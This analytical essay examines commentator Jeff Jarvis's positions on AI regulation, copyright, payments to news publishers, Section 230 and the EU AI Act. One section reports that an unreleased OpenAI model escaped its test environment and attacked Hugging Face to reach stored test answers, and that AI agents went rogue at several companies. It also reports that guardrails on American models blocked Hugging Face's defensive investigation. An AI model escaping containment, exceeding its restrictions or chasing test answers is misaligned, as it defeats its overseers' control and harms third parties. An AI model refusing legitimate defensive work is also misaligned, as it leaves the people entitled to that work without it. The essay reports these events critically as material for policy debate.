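A size threshold removes much of the objection about cost. SB 1047 had one based on the cost of training a model. SB 53 concentrates on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to TechCrunch's *Why California's SB 53 might provide a meaningful check* (2025), so the small developer in the example would pay nothing. The law also sets up a public computing cluster to widen access to AI development, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Amodei has replied to the charge of regulatory capture in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), where he says Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow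 down frontier companies. He has an interest in saying so, but a rule that exempts small developers does not put a heavy burden on them.

SB 53's disclosure and reporting duties also fall far short of making large developers liable for everything their customers do. Jarvis's comparison with the press is an argument against unlimited liability, and much model-level regulation imposes far less than that.

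A law that uses thresholds to exempt small developers could still hurt them. If a large company were held responsible for whatever others did with a model it had published, it might stop publishing models, and small developers would lose the free models they build on. Jarvis is not known to have made this point, though it would strengthen his case.

### Model licensing

Jarvis is not known to have commented directly on the model licensing that Altman asked for in 2023. He came close in the ConnectSafely interview, when the host, Larry Magid, wondered why Altman would sign the extinction statement if not to discourage competition. Jarvis talked about TESCREAL, then connected the attitude behind such warnings with regulatory capture: "Let only the big and powerful companies do this." He was describing a motive and did not mention a license.

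Jarvis touched on the subject again in two episodes of his podcast in June 2026. On June 17 the panel discussed Fable, an Anthropic model that the company had switched off after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, had described the White House's intervention over Mythos, another Anthropic model, as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 875 transcript* (2026), Jarvis asks what precedent the Fable order sets for a government that thinks it can regulate AI, and remarks that France looks pretty good right now. He sounds unhappy with the order but does not say what he would replace it with. The administration lifted the controls at the end of the month, according to CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party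 Audits of Frontier Labs*.

A week later, the law professor Olivier Sylvain told Jarvis that broadcast licensing, despite its corruption, had at least allowed some oversight. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 876 transcript* (2026), Jarvis replied that broadcasting was an exception to the First Amendment and asked whether the rules for the internet should be closer to those for print.

Jarvis's opposition to model licensing is therefore inferred from his views on liability, open source and the press. The inference is fair, but his complaint that companies rushed their products to market complicates it, because reviewing products before release is an obvious remedy.

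### Harm that no user asked for

In Jarvis's examples, somebody gives the machine a bad instruction or trusts it too much. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can do damage even when nobody makes either mistake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had agents go rogue by the end of August 2026, according to PBS News Hour's *AI agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026).

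Jarvis has commented on the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. PBS News Hour reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents violated their restrictions and hacked the company without being told to. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 880 transcript* (2026), the analyst Nate B. Jones explains that OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, which escaped its closed test environment and went after the test answers stored at Hugging Face. A printing press can't take actions like these on its own.

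Jarvis said on the show that guardrails had failed in two ways. OpenAI had not anticipated all the guardrails it needed. Then, when Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with leading American models, their guardrails blocked the work, and it had to use a Chinese model. The second failure is good evidence for his idea of a general machine, because defending a network takes much the same knowledge as attacking one. The first is weaker evidence. Jones had just told him that OpenAI deliberately left the model relatively unguarded and relied on surrounding systems to contain it. Those systems failed, and they were OpenAI's responsibility.

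Jarvis was discussing guardrails and did not say who should be liable. He could answer that his rule already covers OpenAI because it was running the test, which made it the user as well as the maker. This reconstructed answer works for the Hugging Face case, but not for one in which an ordinary customer gives an agent a harmless task and the agent breaks into someone's system while doing it. The customer asked for nothing wrong and had no output to check until after the break-in.

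Jarvis could apply to that case a distinction he drew in the conversation with Sylvain, between a product's design and the content that passes through it. An agent that ignores its limits looks like a badly designed product. Jarvis has not applied the distinction to agents, and if he did, he would be accepting that some responsibility lies at the level of the model.

### Guardrails that work in part

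A guardrail can be imperfect and still prevent some harm. The security researcher Alex Stamos described one on Jarvis's podcast, during the discussion of Fable. The model could find a particular flaw in a program if told where to look, but it would not search the entire core of the Linux operating system for flaws and then write a complete attack, as Mythos could. Stamos agreed with Jarvis that nobody can make such guardrails foolproof.

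Jarvis could reply that he has only ever called failsafe guardrails futile and doesn't object to a limit like Fable's. This is again a reconstruction, and he has not always made that distinction. *Reflections in the 'Woke' Mirror* refers to the "folly" of guardrails in general, on the ground that people can make a tool do anything. If he means only that no guardrail is perfect, hardly anyone disagrees, but that doesn't excuse a developer from installing an imperfect one.

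Partial measures are hardest to make work for open models. In the Hugging Face discussion, Jarvis asked whether guardrails become irrelevant once people run a model on their own computers and can remove them. His co-host Leo Laporte said that a user could leave off a filter that runs outside the model, and Jones added that retraining could also change the model's behavior. Jarvis wants open models to flourish, so a safeguard that still worked after a model was published ought to appeal to him, but only the company that trains the model could build it in.

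## What has Jarvis said about particular laws and bills?

Jarvis has said much more about bills that affect journalism than about bills written to control AI. He addressed both on January 10, 2024, at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI and the future of journalism. The other witnesses were lobbyists for publishers and broadcasters and the chief executive of a magazine company. In *In the echo chamber*, he calls himself the "odd man out". Jarvis opposed three proposals that the lobbyists and senators agreed on: that AI companies should pay for all the media they use, that publishers should be able to bargain with online platforms as a group, and that generative AI should lose the protection of Section 230, which shields online services from most liability for what their users post.

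### Paying for training material

Jarvis bases his case against compulsory payment on the early history of radio. His written testimony describes how newspapers threatened to stop printing program listings unless broadcasters signed the Biltmore Agreement of 1933, which limited radio to two news updates a day, without advertising, and made commentators wait twelve hours before discussing an event. The restrictions did not last, and radio stations still read out what newspapers report. Jarvis asks why AI should not have the same right to read and learn. He later said he meant this as a metaphor, and that claiming the right for Google or Meta would have opened "a whole can of PR worms".

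The analogy works for facts, which copyright does not protect, so a newsreader may report what a newspaper found out. But a developer copies the whole article to train a model, and a station that read the whole article on air would be in legal trouble. The dispute is therefore about whether copying an entire text to extract patterns from it is fair use. Jarvis thinks it is, because teaching a model how the words "White" and "House" are related does not replace the article. He accused the magazine executive of blurring the difference between training a model and reproducing text in its answers. The senators replied that if fair use extended that far, copyright would become meaningless.

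Jarvis also corrected the New York Times, which claims in its lawsuit against OpenAI that copyright has protected newsgathering since the nation's founding. The 1790 law covered only charts, maps and books, and copyright did not cover newspapers until 1909. He is right about the history, but newspapers have had protection for more than a century.

His stronger argument is that if reliable news moves behind paywalls, people and machines will be left with propaganda and spam. He was disturbed that the Times had told Common Crawl, a foundation that archives the web for researchers, to erase the newspaper's articles. He was delighted to find his own books in Books3, a data set used to train language models, which he thought was probably pirated. Other authors sued, and in June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library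 of pirated copies was not. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Jarvis had conceded that it is fair to ask how a company acquires its material.

He cites Norway as a better model. Schibsted, a large media company, invited Norwegian publishers to contribute their work to a Norwegian language model. A national organization arranged a blanket deal that individual companies could opt out of, and they planned to decide how to share the value once the project became commercial. The arrangement is sensible, but because the publishers gave permission and expected to discuss payment, it is closer to content licensing than to the free use Jarvis defends in the United States.

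He made a related argument to the US Copyright Office, which opened an inquiry into AI in August 2023. Arnold & Porter's *Copyright Office Seeks Comments on Compulsory Copyright License for Generative AI* (2024) explains that the office asked whether Congress should consider a compulsory license for training material. Such a license lets a developer use a work without the owner's consent for a fee set by law or by a public body. Jarvis told the senators that he had responded with concern, and that technology companies already let publishers opt out through robots.txt, a file listing the pages that web crawlers should not visit. Crawlers can ignore the file, and it cannot remove an article from a model already trained on it.

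In its *Reply Comments* (2023), the Association of American Publishers declared "forceful opposition" to what technology companies and their investors had told the Copyright Office. Many copyright owners also dislike compulsory licenses, which take away their right to refuse. In a May 2025 report, the Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, and recommended letting a voluntary licensing market develop.

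The courts are still deciding the matter. In September, *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) counted 142 US copyright cases over AI. Butterick represents the plaintiffs in eight of them. That month, the US government told the court hearing the cases against OpenAI that it considers AI training fair use. Congress does not appear to have made payment compulsory.

### Making platforms pay for news

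The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2021, would have exempted publishers from antitrust law so that they could negotiate jointly for payment from the largest platforms. Jarvis calls it "legislated blackmail" because platforms would have to bargain for the right to link to news. He says it favors large news organizations, which he defines as those earning more than $100,000 a year. That is a low threshold for a large organization, since $100,000 would barely pay for two reporters, but he is right that it excludes many start-ups. The bill expired with the Congress that ended in January 2025, and no version is known to have become law since.

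Canada passed a law of this kind, Bill C-18, in 2023. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year in return for an exemption, and Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram. Jarvis told the Senate that Facebook lost no traffic while publishers lost up to a third of theirs. *Oregon Senate Bill 686* (Jarvis, 2025), a paper for Oregon legislators, puts the publishers' loss at up to half. Jarvis also cited a calculation by Jeff Elgie, who runs a chain of local news sites, that only C$42 million of Google's money is new for print and digital publishers. About a third of the total goes to broadcasters, and C$25 million of the remaining C$67 million replaces payments that Google was already making.

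The economist Haaris Mateen drew the opposite lesson from Canada, telling Courthouse News that the platforms "will pay". He and his colleagues estimated that the platforms would owe American publishers between $11.9 billion and $13.9 billion a year under the federal bill. By the same method, Google would owe California's publishers $1.4 billion. Canada has about as many people as California, but Google settled there for roughly US$73 million, about a twentieth of the California estimate, and Meta blocked news on its platforms there.

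Jarvis wrote most about California's version, which would have made the biggest platforms pay publishers a "journalism usage fee" based on how often links to their work appeared. In his analysis *The California Journalism Preservation Act* (2024), he objected that the bill set no cap on the fees, did not require publishers to account for the money, and would benefit newspaper chains owned by hedge funds. The bill also barred platforms from retaliating by dropping a publisher's links, which he considered compelled speech. In *This is no way to save the news* (2024), written after legislators amended the bill to charge for "accessing" news, he called it a tax on reading. In the same post, he attacked a New York tax credit for newspapers and broadcasters because it left out digital and nonprofit newsrooms.

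Jarvis also proposed alternatives, such as New Jersey's Civic Information Consortium, which awards grants to local news projects on their merits and requires recipients to account for the money.

Jarvis's best evidence that links help publishers comes from Germany. When the publisher Axel Springer refused to let Google show extracts from its articles for free, its visits from Google Search fell by 40% and those from Google News by 80%, and it gave in after two weeks. This shows that the links were valuable, but also that even one of Europe's largest publishers could not hold out against Google alone, which is the main reason for letting publishers bargain together. A commentary in CalMatters (2024) argues for joint bargaining on those grounds, calling Google and Meta's role in the news business "integral and inescapable". Jarvis has a good case against the way these bills distribute money,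 but his traffic figures are not evidence against the complaint about Google's power over publishers.

### The other industry he accuses

In these disputes, Jarvis accuses the news business of writing its own laws. He told the senators that publishers might extend copyright to AI and so disadvantage small competitors "in an act of regulatory capture". He thinks publishers, like AI companies, warn of disaster and then ask for a law that helps them. Publishers said in the 1930s that radio endangered democracy, and the Times uses similar language about OpenAI.

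The evidence against the publishers is stronger than the evidence against the AI companies. The publishers' trade association, the News/Media Alliance, openly championed the federal bill and its state versions, and its members stood to receive the money. The AI companies mostly fought the strict laws that their warnings were supposed to produce. Jarvis's other word, "protectionist", describes what the publishers did more accurately than "regulatory capture", which fits only loosely because these bills would have governed Google and Meta.

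Jarvis's argument about small competitors is persuasive for content licensing. OpenAI can afford deals with major publishers that a start-up or an open-source project usually can't, so compulsory payment could strengthen the companies he distrusts. The argument doesn't apply to California's bill, which covered only platforms owned by companies with a billion monthly users, or with sales or a market value above $550 billion.

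The outcome of that bill is awkward for Jarvis. *How To Save The News* (Jarvis, 2024) describes a summer of negotiation over two California bills and a counterproposal from Google. He had already urged legislators to take Google's offer seriously. According to his Oregon paper, California's bill did not pass "after Google negotiated a separate agreement". Google had negotiated a replacement for a law it disliked. If Anthropic or OpenAI did the same with an AI safety bill, Jarvis would probably call it capture. He could answer that Google's offer was better for local news than the bill, but that is a separate question from who wrote the deal.

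### Section 230 and generative AI

At the hearing, the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, said that no witness in his series on AI had opposed excluding generative AI from Section 230. Jarvis told Blumenthal that he was the first to disagree. He worries about any attempt to cut back the law, because it lets platforms host conversation without being liable for every post and remove what they don't want. He also resisted making Meta verify and take down fake videos or face lawsuits, and warned against "legislating official truth".

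The case for exclusion starts with the wording of Section 230, which protects a service from liability for information that somebody else provides, whereas a chatbot generates its own answers. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, said in 2023 that they did not think it covered such output. If they are right, the exclusion would mostly confirm what the law already means. Jarvis's defense of online conversation is convincing for a forum where users post their own comments, but less so for a company whose own product generates libel.

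Jarvis answered with his history of printers, booksellers and authors, which leads him to put most of the responsibility on users. He had been less sure two months earlier, when he wrote in his November 2023 blog post *Artificial general bullshit* that holding users to account "could be unfair" when they might not know that the technology or its makers were misleading them. That doubt is a good reason not to give the makers blanket immunity.

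In June 2023, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a bill to make the exclusion explicit. It also expired in January 2025, and Congress is not known to have passed a replacement.

### Europe and open-source models

In the same post, Jarvis reported that Andrew Ng, a cofounder of Google Brain, was having to persuade governments not to outlaw open-source models, an idea that Jarvis said was being "bandied about in the EU". He repeated the remark in a ConnectSafely interview published on March 15, 2024, two days after the European Parliament approved the AI Act.

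The Act does not ban open-source models, and it exempts open-source AI systems from its rules unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under certain transparency duties. It also excuses developers of open general-purpose models from some of the technical documentation that other developers must prepare, though they must still publish a summary of their training data and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. They lose this exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

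Jarvis said only that Europeans had talked about a ban, which the Act doesn't disprove. But for most models, the Act places lighter requirements on developers of open models than on developers of closed ones. It could still discourage developers from releasing the largest open models, since they can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

He also wrote that Europe was discussing whether to hold developers responsible for everything anyone does with their models, an idea he called unrealistic. The Act gives developers specific duties and sets fines for violations, but it does not make them liable for everything done with their models.

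### AI safety laws and the call to slow down

Jarvis is not known to have taken a position on SB 1047, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or a federal override of state AI laws, though he has had opportunities to do so. He was a host of *Sausages in the Mist* (2024), an episode of This Week in Google that covered Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047. The show's listing links to an article by Masnick that calls the bill terrible, but that does not establish what Jarvis thinks. He also hosted the podcast on October 1, 2025, two days after Newsom signed SB 53, but is not known to have commented on that law.

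Newsom's explanation for the veto resembles Jarvis's general view of regulation. According to KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*, Newsom complained that SB 1047 did not account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. Jarvis might well agree, but he might also have liked other parts of the bill, such as its plan for a public computing cluster.

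Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* that the push for a federal override of state AI laws "keeps coming back". Jarvis argued that California's journalism bill violated the Supremacy Clause, the part of the Constitution that puts federal law above state law. But that argument concerned copyright, which is already a federal matter, so it doesn't show whether he wants Congress to block state AI laws.

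No statement by Jarvis is known on the calls that company leaders made in September 2026 to slow AI development.

### The midterms

In his glossary, Jarvis treats the November 2026 midterms as a defeat for the "doomers." He uses that word for the people building AI, not for the coalition that united against them.

The distinction is useful because it separates voters who want limits on AI companies from executives who want to be trusted with the technology. But in the election, one of the companies Jarvis accuses of doom-mongering helped fund the side he defends. Anthropic had announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. A critic of the companies could see the donation as another attempt to buy influence over the rules, but it does not fit Jarvis's picture of the public on one side and the doomers on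 the other.

### Shared positions and disclosed interests

AI companies agree with Jarvis about fair use, and platforms have long defended Section 230. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, warned in the Copyright Office's inquiry that changing copyright law could reduce demand for its members' computing services (CCIA, 2023). Jarvis's California paper quotes the association's opinion against payments for links without identifying its members at that point. In *Our testimony to the California Senate Judiciary Committee*, Google's Zaidi (2024) emphasized the billions of visits that Google's search engine sends to publishers, an argument Jarvis also makes.

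Agreeing with the companies does not make Jarvis wrong or their spokesman. He questioned copyright at the World Economic Forum in 2012, long before ChatGPT, and proposed a "creditright" that would reward people who inspire or share a work as well as those who make it. As an author, he might also gain from the payments he opposes. But by the standard he applies to executives' warnings, his own views on copyright would be suspect too, so it is better to judge both the warnings and his views on their merits.

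The professional biography in a footnote to his Senate testimony lists his books and jobs, including director of a journalism center at the City University of New York, but does not mention that technology companies had supported the center. Jarvis (2023) had disclosed this in a post about leaving the university. He thanked friends at Facebook and Google for their support and said he had helped raise about $53 million in all, much of it from foundations and individual donors. He added that no technology company had paid him personally.

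The California paper discloses more. A foundation affiliated with the California Chamber of Commerce commissioned it and paid him, though he says the foundation did not control the content. The Chamber also brought him to Sacramento to meet legislative aides. He also discloses ties to the news industry, including past work for Hearst and Tribune and a seat until 2015 on an advisory board at Digital First Media, a newspaper chain. The money from Google and Facebook went to his university, but senators had good reason to want it in the footnote, because he was advising them on what those companies should pay for news.
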